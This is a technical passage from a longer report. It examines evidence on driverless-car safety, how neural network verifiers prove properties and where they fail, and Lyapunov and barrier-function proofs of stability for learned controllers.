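*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also provides independent support. It examines crashes from 2021 to 2024, when robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 22% of the incidents on this basis, and they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68%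 fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They hit another vehicle from behind at a 91% lower rate and were hit from behind at a 40% lower rate. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

The results differ widely between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, on a small sample. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that these results are based on a total of 64 driverless Waymo crashes, so some cities contributed very few. Waymo's own study found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two studies count different crashes. The IIHS comparison also covers the whole urban area, and Waymo's cars may spend more of their time in its busier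 parts.

#### Deaths and software updates

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, but Waymo had driven only about 50 million driverless miles in that period. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than five times the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo has now driven many more miles, but its analysis combines deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that there are not yet enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even 275 million miles without a death would only lower the upper bound to the national average, which includes freeways and may differ from the rate on city streets alone.

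The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths plausible, since speed contributes to both, but does not establish it. Driverless cars can fail in unfamiliar ways, so their mix of minor and fatal crashes may differ from that of human drivers. In 2023, a driverless car from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path, and then dragged her. A fault that appears only in such a situation could stay hidden for a very long time while the injury statistics look excellent.

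Software updates weaken the evidence further. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo approves its software release by release, so a series of different systems drove its 271 million miles. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and that nobody can say in advance how much harm a bad repair might do. On the strictest view, each update resets the count to zero. Waymo added about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If one version drove all of them without a death, the upper bound on its rate would again be 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

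Resetting the count matters less for injuries, because they are common enough to measure quickly. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars would have about 34 injury crashes at their current rate, and human drivers would have about 189. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the change would be obvious within three months. The reduction in injury crashes has also been steady, at 80% in the first peer-reviewed comparison, which covered 7.1 million miles, and 82% now, although the methods have changed somewhat. So there is good evidence that Waymo's process for releasing software has kept injuries low, but very little evidence about how often any particular version will kill someone.

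Before each release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from tests and analysis. It uses crash statistics to check that decision afterwards and does not present them as proof that the cars are safe enough.

#### Objections to the comparison

According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics argue that comparing Waymo's new cars, which are full of expensive sensors, with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers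 in the latest generation of cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems. However, some of those drivers were drunk or looking at their phones, so the study cannot show whether Waymo meets a standard like Britain's "careful and competent" driver.

According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregated dashboards can serve as public relations because they give little weight to unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. He seems right about what the totals leave out, but his argument does not explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

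A more practical problem is that outsiders can check only one company's crash rate, because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other operators release little or nothing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gets around this by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, those should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results agree with Waymo's, but this method cannot show how often a fleet crashes. David Harkey, the IIHS president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But he doubts that the present reporting system could keep track of a large expansion, and his researchers say that reading every crash description by hand won't remain possible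 as fleets grow.

### Situations that an average hides

A failure rate measured over all conditions can be accurate and still be badly wrong for some of them. For example, none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

Herd and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that detects objects in car-camera images. They tested it on 10,000 images from a public driving dataset that records the weather and time of day for each image. The model found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the images, or 65%, and a sample that large makes the estimate precise to within a percentage point. Their method, CUBICS, divides the operational domain into situations and keeps a separate count for each.

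| Situation | People in the images | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the model found 5 of 22 people. Those 22 cases are less than a thousandth of the data, so the overall figure of 65% would barely have changed if the model had missed all of them. A car designed around that figure would rely far too heavily on its detector in fog.

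With only 22 cases, the true detection rate in fog could be anywhere between about 8% and 45%. Even the top of that range is well below 65%, so the model probably does have a real weakness in fog, although several of the 22 people may come from the same few images, which would make the sample less informative. Herd and colleagues instead treat the situation mainly as a gap in the evidence, which calls for more testing or a ban on driving in those conditions. For trucks on a foggy night, the data contained a single example, which the model missed, so the raw detection rate of 0% means almost nothing. CUBICS reports 33% and marks it as highly uncertain.

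Dividing up the data makes such gaps visible but leaves less data for each situation. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, and a tester needs 300 detections without a miss to show a miss rate below 1% in just one of them. The National Academies committee asked developers to set an accuracy target for each scenario, but they can probably do this only for fairly broad scenarios. Failures may still cluster within a broad scenario. Herd and colleagues give the example of pedestrians in dark clothing at night, whom their categories group with other pedestrians.

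Their method also gives old evidence the same weight as new. If the model or the streets change, thousands of earlier successes can keep the estimate high after performance has fallen.

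## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained network is a long formula, so a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, even when there are too many to test. To set up the proof, an engineer needs the network, a region of inputs, and a property that the output must have throughout that region. For the model that shuts off the chemical vessel's feed, the region could be all sensor readings with the pressure above 20 bar, and the property could be that the model outputs "shut".

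A program called a verifier then tries either to prove that the property holds everywhere in the region or to find a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If it runs out of time, we still don't know whether the property holds. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to find and to check, because it has to rule out every possible counterexample.

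### Bounding the output

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A very small network of this kind, with one input and two ReLUs, is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 2, and an engineer wants to prove that y is never negative. A graph would show this, because y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. But nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to work from the formula.

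The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a range of values through each step. Since x is between 0 and 2, so is ReLU(x). Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. Taking the smallest value of the first term and the largest of the second gives

y ≥ 0 − 1 = −1

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first term is 0 only when x = 0, and the second is 1 only when x = 2. Interval bounds lose the information that both terms depend on the same x.

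Linear bounds keep that information by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Here, ReLU(x) is simply x, because x is never negative. ReLU(x − 1) is 0 until x = 1 and then rises to 1 at x = 2, so it never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends, which is x/2. Therefore

y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2

and x/2 is never negative in this region, which completes the proof.

Straight lines fit badly where a ReLU bends. If x can go down to −1, both ReLUs bend inside the region. The best lines are then x/3 below the first ReLU and (x + 1)/3 above the second, and they give only y ≥ −1/3, although the true minimum is still 0.

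The remedy is to split the region and bound each part separately. In the original example, splitting at x = 1 is enough to make even interval bounds work:

- For x from 0 to 1, the first term is at least 0 and the second is exactly 0, so y ≥ 0.
- For x from 1 to 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so y ≥ 0.

Branch and bound repeats this step automatically. The verifier discards every part of the region where its bounds prove the property and splits the others again, until nothing is left or it finds a counterexample. It can also split on a ReLU instead of an input, with one case where the ReLU outputs zero and another where it passes its input through. Once it has fixed every ReLU to one of these cases, only linear formulas remain, and finding their exact minimum is routine.

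### Why splitting can take too long

A ReLU needs no split if its input has the same sign throughout the region. Each remaining ReLU can double the number of cases, so 20 can produce about a million cases and 300 about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Splitting the inputs has the same problem, because halving the range of one input doubles the number of regions. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 regions, which is manageable, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving all their ranges would give a number of regions with 925 digits.

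Tight bounds let the verifier discard large parts of the region early. But in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes test problems that connect verifying networks to solving logic puzzles. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some setting of up to 100 true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. Edoardo Manino, one of the organisers, turned each puzzle into a small network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Four tools solved all 100 of these problems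 in 2026, but another solved only 31.

### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes too close. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for typical aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

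Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on these networks. It extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLUs, and split a ReLU only when necessary. The researchers wrote down ten properties the advice should have. For example, a network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. Reluplex proved most of the properties tested and found counterexamples to others. Some runs took days, and some never finished.

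Researchers still use these properties to compare verifiers. The standard set has 186 cases, covering four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per case, and the winning tool took about two seconds on many of them.

However, each property concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of turns, each of which changes the next input. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with a model of how the aircraft move. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and another aircraft that only flies straight. Even under these generous assumptions, they found encounters in which following the advice led to a collision. This shows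 that a network can pass many sensible checks and still fail to prevent collisions. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result is not evidence against later versions of ACAS Xu.

The 186 cases had been a standard test for years by then, but none of them could have revealed the problem. Sasaki and colleagues, who report on a separate 2026 competition for networks that control moving systems, note that VNN-COMP focuses on properties of the network alone. Proving properties of the whole control loop, or that a controller stays stable over time, also requires a model of the aircraft or other machine.

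### What verifiers could solve in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. They competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related cases. A benchmark went into the regular track if at least half the participants voted for it. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools and competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

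The tool α,β-CROWN won both times, solving 2,575 regular cases (about 95%) in 2025 and 3,164 of 3,373 (94%) in 2026. These totals overstate its performance because nearly a third of the 2026 cases involve very small networks that classify sentences. The results for individual benchmarks vary much more.

| 2026 benchmark | Parameters in the network | Input values | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
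|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 62% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 seconds | 80% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

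The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but some of these allowed only one pixel to change, which left a small region to search. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their cases stayed unsolved. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to approximate with straight lines than a ReLU is. For the traffic signs, the tools found a counterexample in every case they solved and proved no properties.

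The percentages for the small photos and the transformers would be higher if the designers had not removed the easiest cases. But the transformers have only two or three layers each and are far simpler than those in commercial use.

#### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 wrong results in 2026. A new tool, Agate, produced 955 of them, and its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a late programming error. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong results, and even the winner gave one. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers had used AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, to write it in two months.

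These counts include two kinds of mistake. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof could put an unsafe network into service. Some tools report that a property holds without having proved it. For example, SobolBox, which produced most of the wrong results in 2025, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if none of them breaks it. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof.

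False proofs can also go unnoticed. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 of the transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, and its results may well be correct. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases in which a standard search finds a counterexample. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

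One answer is to build test problems whose answers the designers already know, as with the logic puzzles. Another is to make the verifier write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, you can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The checker only has to repeat the arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker like this for proofs from the verifier Marabou. The VNN-COMP organisers want to require such proofs eventually. They also want benchmarks that track progress from year to year, less tuning of tools to particular benchmarks, and stricter tests for wrong answers.

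### Small changes to an image

Even a correct proof may establish something of little use. Proofs about image classifiers usually establish local robustness, which means that slight changes to the pixels of a particular image won't change the label the network gives it. This property matters because researchers have often found that changes too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel an image. But fog, glare or a pedestrian in an unusual pose changes an image far more than the proof covers.

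Proving even this much is difficult. Ladner and colleagues describe six classifiers whose developer trained them to make robustness easier to prove. One of them labels 84% of small test photos correctly. For 66% of the photos, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 2/255, which is less than 1% of its range. For another classifier, which had to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%, so the developer gave up a lot of accuracy and still could not prove robustness for most photos.

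Each proof also applies to only one photo and images very similar to it. A car's camera will record images that no one has verified, and a verifier that takes seconds or minutes per image cannot keep up with the camera. The developer could use the 66% as an estimate for future images, but the guarantee would then be statistical.

Researchers have responded by choosing regions that represent realistic changes. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the region contains the changes to an image caused by moving the camera. The winning tool solved 99 of the 100 cases in 2026, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Another benchmark uses a second network to slant handwritten digits, and several tools solved all 72 of its cases. This change is more realistic, but reading digits is much easier than driving.

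For networks that take in physical measurements, engineers can often prove properties more relevant than robustness. For example, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties require the prediction to stay in a plausible range whenever the sensor readings are in a given range. Others require it to move in the right direction when certain readings rise. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 cases and found counterexamples in 17 of them. An engineer could use the counterexamples to correct the network before anyone relied on it.

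### Properties that nobody can write down

A car maker cannot prove that its detector finds every pedestrian, no matter how fast the verifier is, because nobody can express "there is a pedestrian in this image" as a condition on pixels.

One way around this is to use a second network that generates the images. A VNN-COMP benchmark includes a network that takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier treats this generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network. It is then easy to state the property that the estimated distance must be close to the input distance. The verifier also has to cover a range of only five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. In 2026, the two best tools solved 20 of the 21 cases, 12 of them by finding counterexamples.

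However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If its training photos contained no motorcycles at dusk, it probably produces none, so the proof would not cover them. Engineers would need to show that the generator can produce every image that matters, and they have no formula for that either. They can compare its images with real ones, but this is still testing rather than proof.

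Language raises a similar difficulty. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are meant for tasks such as recognising medical questions that a chatbot might answer with harmful advice. A larger language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The designers rephrase the sentence in various ways and draw the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in this box.

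In 2026, 662 of the 1,080 boxes contained a counterexample. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A patient could also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof takes the larger language model's output as given, so it does not cover that model's mistakes.

A more modest approach is to prove one part of the system and test the other. Engineers can specify exactly what a car must do once its detector reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and they can try to prove that the controller does it. They then measure how often the detector misses people. This is sensible, but the proof doesn't cover pedestrians the detector misses, so the car as a whole is only as reliable as the detector. A different safeguard is to leave the network unproved and have a simpler component override its unsafe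 outputs.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A proof that the exact sum never exceeds 0.6 would be correct, but a computer that added in the first order would still exceed it. A network adds thousands of numbers at each layer, and different processors may add them in different orders.

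In the 2025 neural network verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with exact checking and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The number of wrong results rose from 62 with exact checking to 495 with the tolerance. On one image benchmark, the tool NNV reported that the property held in 190 of 200 cases. It came first with exact checking, but with the tolerance, 19 of its answers counted as errors and it came last. Rounding may not fully explain these errors, because NNV also includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

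For 2026, the organisers fixed the software version used to check counterexamples. A counterexample that violates the property only when a small tolerance is allowed still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that claims to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues accept that the result in these borderline cases still depends on the software and hardware.

Engineers can avoid most borderline cases by proving more than they need. If an output must never be negative, they can prove that it is always at least 0.001 and show that rounding errors are smaller than that. They would need to repeat the rounding analysis if they moved the network to a different processor. A verifier can also account for rounding in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both years, say that its results account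 for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics chip.

The most thorough approach is to verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software itself. It presents 912 test problems in C that include the computer's rounding, and uses them to evaluate eight general-purpose software verifiers. The largest networks in the collection have 170,000 parameters, which is more than enough for a controller like those in ACAS Xu, but VGG-16 has about 800 times as many.

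## Proving that a learned controller is stable

Engineers want a proof about the whole loop of learned controller and machine, not just about individual outputs. They usually try to prove that the loop is stable, which means that after a disturbance it returns to its set point (the state the controller is meant to hold) without straying far on the way.

An autopilot has to return the aircraft to steady flight after every gust. Similarly, when a large power station fails, the other generators on the grid must bring the frequency back to 50 or 60 hertz, or protective equipment will start disconnecting them too. *Science of Safe AI* lists aerospace, robotics and autonomous vehicles as fields where engineers have long defined safety as keeping the system's state within a safe set.

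### Errors in a feedback loop

Suppose a controller like the X8's corrects a deviation fifty times a second. Within one second, a one-degree error shrinks to less than a tenth of a degree if each correction leaves it 5% smaller, but grows past 11 degrees if each correction leaves it 5% larger. The individual commands may hardly differ between the two cases, so a test that scores commands one at a time could rate the two controllers as nearly equal.

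An error confined to a few states can also do a lot of damage. Let x be the deviation from the set point and u the controller's command. Suppose the plant, as engineers call the machine under control, follows the equation

dx/dt = x + u

Without control, any deviation grows, like the lean of a pole balanced on its end. The command u = −2x turns the equation into dx/dt = −x, so the deviation shrinks toward zero. A network might learn this rule perfectly except between x = 0.5 and x = 0.6, where its command is too high by 1. It would be right on 95% of states drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. But any deviation that starts above 0.6 would fall to 0.6 and get stuck there, because just below that point the faulty command pushes it back up.

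### Lyapunov functions

Simulation cannot prove stability, because there are infinitely many starting states and each path goes on forever. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to avoid following the paths. A marble rolling in a bowl keeps losing energy to friction, so it must end up at the bottom, whatever route it takes. A Lyapunov function V is a similar quantity for any system. It gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

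- V is zero at the set point.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V falls over time from every state except the set point.

The third condition concerns only a single instant. The plant's equation gives the direction in which each state moves, and calculus gives the rate at which V changes. A network verifier can check the condition for a whole region of states at once.

In the example, suppose the network gives u = −2x + e(x), where the error e(x) is never larger than 0.1 in either direction. The loop then follows dx/dt = −x + e(x). With V = x²,

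dV/dt = 2x × dx/dt = −2x² + 2x e(x)

The last term is at most 0.2|x|, so

dV/dt ≤ −2|x| (|x| − 0.1)

The right-hand side is negative whenever |x| is above 0.1, so V falls and the state moves towards the band between −0.1 and 0.1. A state that starts at x = 1 is within 0.11 of the set point after five seconds. Inside the band V may rise again, but the state cannot leave, because V would have to rise outside the band, where it can only fall.

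The proof does not guarantee that the state reaches zero. If the error is always +0.1, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + 0.1 and the state settles at 0.1. The X8 showed a small, steady offset of this kind in flight. To prove that the state reaches zero, an engineer must show that the error shrinks near the set point. If |e(x)| is never more than half of |x|, then dV/dt ≤ −x², which is negative everywhere except at zero.

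At a minimum, the network's command must be exactly right at the set point. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, ensure this by subtracting the network's output at the set point. They say that two earlier methods got this wrong and that the error invalidated their proofs of convergence.

Verification is also difficult very close to the set point, where V falls so slowly that tiny errors in the verifier's bounds hide the decrease. Many proofs therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the set point and show only that the state ends up near it, as in the example. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) includes this neighbourhood in its proof for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables. The proof applies a classical test to a linear approximation of the loop near the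 set point and uses a solver to check V elsewhere.

### The region of attraction

The example ignores the limits of real motors. Suppose the command cannot exceed 1 in either direction. At x = 1.5, the strongest correction gives dx/dt = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the deviation keeps growing whatever the network does. The system recovers only from deviations smaller than 1. A system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it returns to its set point. A gust that pushes an aircraft outside this region can make it crash even if its controller is stable.

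Engineers usually know only part of this region. A verifier checks that V falls throughout a box of states, but a path could leave the box even as V falls, and the proof does not cover the states outside. The engineer therefore chooses a level c low enough that all states with V below c lie inside the box. A path that starts in one of these states cannot leave the set, because V would have to rise.

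The region where stability is guaranteed can leave out much of the verified box. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained controllers to balance a pendulum. With the best of their six kinds of Lyapunov function, the guaranteed region averaged 23% of the box they had verified. A plain quadratic function, much like x², gave about 10%. They then verified larger boxes without retraining, which made the best region about six times bigger.

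### Barrier functions

A drone could return to its set point but hit the ceiling on the way. To rule this out, engineers use a barrier function B, which is negative in every forbidden state. The system starts where B is zero or more, and B must never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its own value. As B approaches zero, the maximum rate at which it can fall also approaches zero, so B never becomes negative.

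For a drone at height h under a 3-metre ceiling, take B = 3 − h. If the multiple is 1 per second, the drone's climb rate in metres per second may not exceed its distance to the ceiling in metres. The drone may climb at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 metres below the ceiling, but only up to 10 cm/s when it is 10 centimetres below.

A real drone cannot change its climb rate instantly, so B must also depend on speed. A drone climbing at 5 m/s needs 1.25 metres to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s². If it is only a metre below the ceiling, it is still outside the forbidden region but can no longer avoid entering it. A valid barrier function must exclude such states and ensure that every remaining state has at least one command that keeps the drone safe.

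*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers have used barrier functions for robot arms, cruise control, walking robots and satellites. Barrier functions for complicated machines are hard to find by hand, so researchers train neural networks to represent them. The bottleneck is checking the network, because a verifier has to bound both the network's output and how steeply that output changes.

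A barrier proof doesn't show that the system does its job. A drone that never takes off will never hit the ceiling.

### Training the controller and the proof together

For a learned controller, V is usually a second network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained the two in stages:

1. Train the controller to imitate a simple conventional one.
2. Train V to meet the Lyapunov conditions for that controller.
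3. Train both together, with a penalty wherever V fails to fall.
4. During this training, search for counterexamples by starting at random states and moving in whichever direction makes V rise most. Add any that turn up to the training data.
5. After a set number of passes, run a verifier. If it finds a counterexample, add that too and go back to step 3.

The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample is left. The pair carried out both of the first two steps because training both networks from scratch often fails. They also designed some of the V networks to always be zero at the set point and positive elsewhere, so the verifier had to check only the third condition. The best design passed the verifier at the first attempt in all five pendulum runs, while an ordinary network needed about five attempts on average.

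Searching for counterexamples can reveal problems that simulation misses. Li, Zhong and colleagues first trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart without the counterexample stage. Every simulated path they sampled returned to the set point, but a search still found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. Such states mean that stability has not yet been proved, though the controller may still be stable if the problem is in the Lyapunov function V. When they added the counterexample stage, the verifier succeeded in every run.

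### How far the proofs reach

Even the largest systems with full stability proofs are small. The table shows results from Li, Zhong and colleagues, including how long their verifier took.

| System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Proof that the state returns close to the set point | 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Proof that the state returns close to the set point | 21 hours |
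| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof only that the state stays within a smaller set | 58 hours |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but over a million simulated paths returned | – |

For the pole on a cart, the guaranteed region is about 330 times larger than the best previous one. On one two-variable system, a check that took an older solver almost 11 hours now takes 4 seconds. The paper also reports a region 150,000 times larger for the six-variable drone, but supports that figure only with a search that found no counterexamples. A model of a fixed-wing aircraft like the X8 needs about nine variables for its speeds, angles and rotation rates, and more if it includes delays.

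Ledesma Martin and Pauli needed about four minutes for training and verification on the pendulum, but their pendulum is an easy case because, by their figures, its motor is about eight times as strong as needed to hold it horizontal. A more flexible certificate is also not always better. On their other system, a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic function gave the largest guaranteed region after expansion, more than twice the size of the largest from a neural V.

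Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained and verified a controller for a drone with ten state variables in under 11 minutes. They proved a different property, contraction, meaning that any two paths of the system get closer together over time. If one of them is the planned path, the drone converges to it. The large region they verified covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis and tilts up to 22.5 degrees.

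However, they did not prove that the drone stays in this region, and some simulated paths left it before coming back. The guarantee holds only for drones that start close enough to the planned path. The paper's simplest bound covers a hovering drone only if it starts less than 6 centimetres away, even if its speed and tilt are exactly right. The true figure may be much larger but is hard to compute. The proof also puts no limit on the controller's commands, so it may rely on thrust changes or turns that real motors can't produce.

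All three papers report simulations rather than tests on hardware. The X8's network did fly, but nobody had proved it stable.

### What the proof assumes

A Lyapunov proof is about equations, and engineers have to justify separately that those equations describe the machine. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, for instance, model their pendulum's motion in steps of a twentieth of a second and treat its speed as constant during each step. At the highest speed in their original box, the pendulum turns 34 degrees in one step, so the approximation is rough there. In one benchmark of the 2026 verification competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, the plant is a small network trained to imitate a drone. Verifiers therefore don't have to handle the trigonometry in the drone's equations, but a proof applies only to the network and not to the drone.

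The example shows what happens when an assumption fails. The original proof guaranteed a band of 0.1 around the set point. Each row below changes one thing, with no limit on the size of the command.

| Difference from the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| The plant follows dx/dt = 1.5x + u | The band doubles to 0.2 |
| The plant follows dx/dt = 2.5x + u | The deviation grows without limit from almost any start |
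| The sensor is wrong by up to 0.05 | The band doubles to 0.2 |
| Wind adds up to 0.3 to dx/dt | The band widens to 0.4 |
| Commands take effect 0.7 seconds late | The system oscillates more and more widely |

Small failures only make the control less precise, but larger ones make the system unstable. Delay causes instability beyond about 0.6 seconds. The X8's oscillation also came largely from a longer delay than its designers had assumed.

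Engineers can allow for some of this in the proof. If they know only that the plant's coefficient lies between 0.8 and 1.2, they can prove stability for the whole range, though the band widens slightly to 0.125. But they have to think of the uncertainty first and put a limit on it.

Researchers often leave such conditions unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems that combine software with physical machinery. They extracted 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions behind them, and labelled each assumption by type. Assumptions about the mathematical model made up 53.8% of the labels, and those about sensors and perception only 8.5%. Even when researchers proved safety, they seldom stated how accurate the system's perception had to be. Many safety guarantees also held only from particular starting states,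 just as stability may hold only within a region of attraction.

The survey covers what researchers write, so it can't show how often these assumptions fail in practice. Some authors may have left out sensor conditions to save space, and the surveyors admit that their broad "abstraction" label may have included others. Only 3% of the guarantee labels concerned stability, so the survey is weak evidence about stability proofs. The surveyors' advice still applies to these proofs. They recommend giving the size and shape of the set of starting states, limiting sensor error, and showing how the result changes as those limits loosen. As an example of a clearly stated condition, they cite a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, whose safety proof holds if the sensor misses no more than a set number of readings in any window of a given length. An engineer can test that condition.

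Other assumptions are harder to ensure in advance because conditions change during use. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Barriers* that a payload or wind can alter a drone's behaviour enough to undermine a barrier guarantee. Their controller learns the disturbance in flight and keeps a wider safety margin while its estimate is uncertain. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and only if the drone's motion varies smoothly. A sudden change, such as a broken propeller, could violate that condition. Engineers can also compare the measured motion with the model's prediction and switch to a backup controller when the two disagree.

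## Checking outputs instead of proving the model

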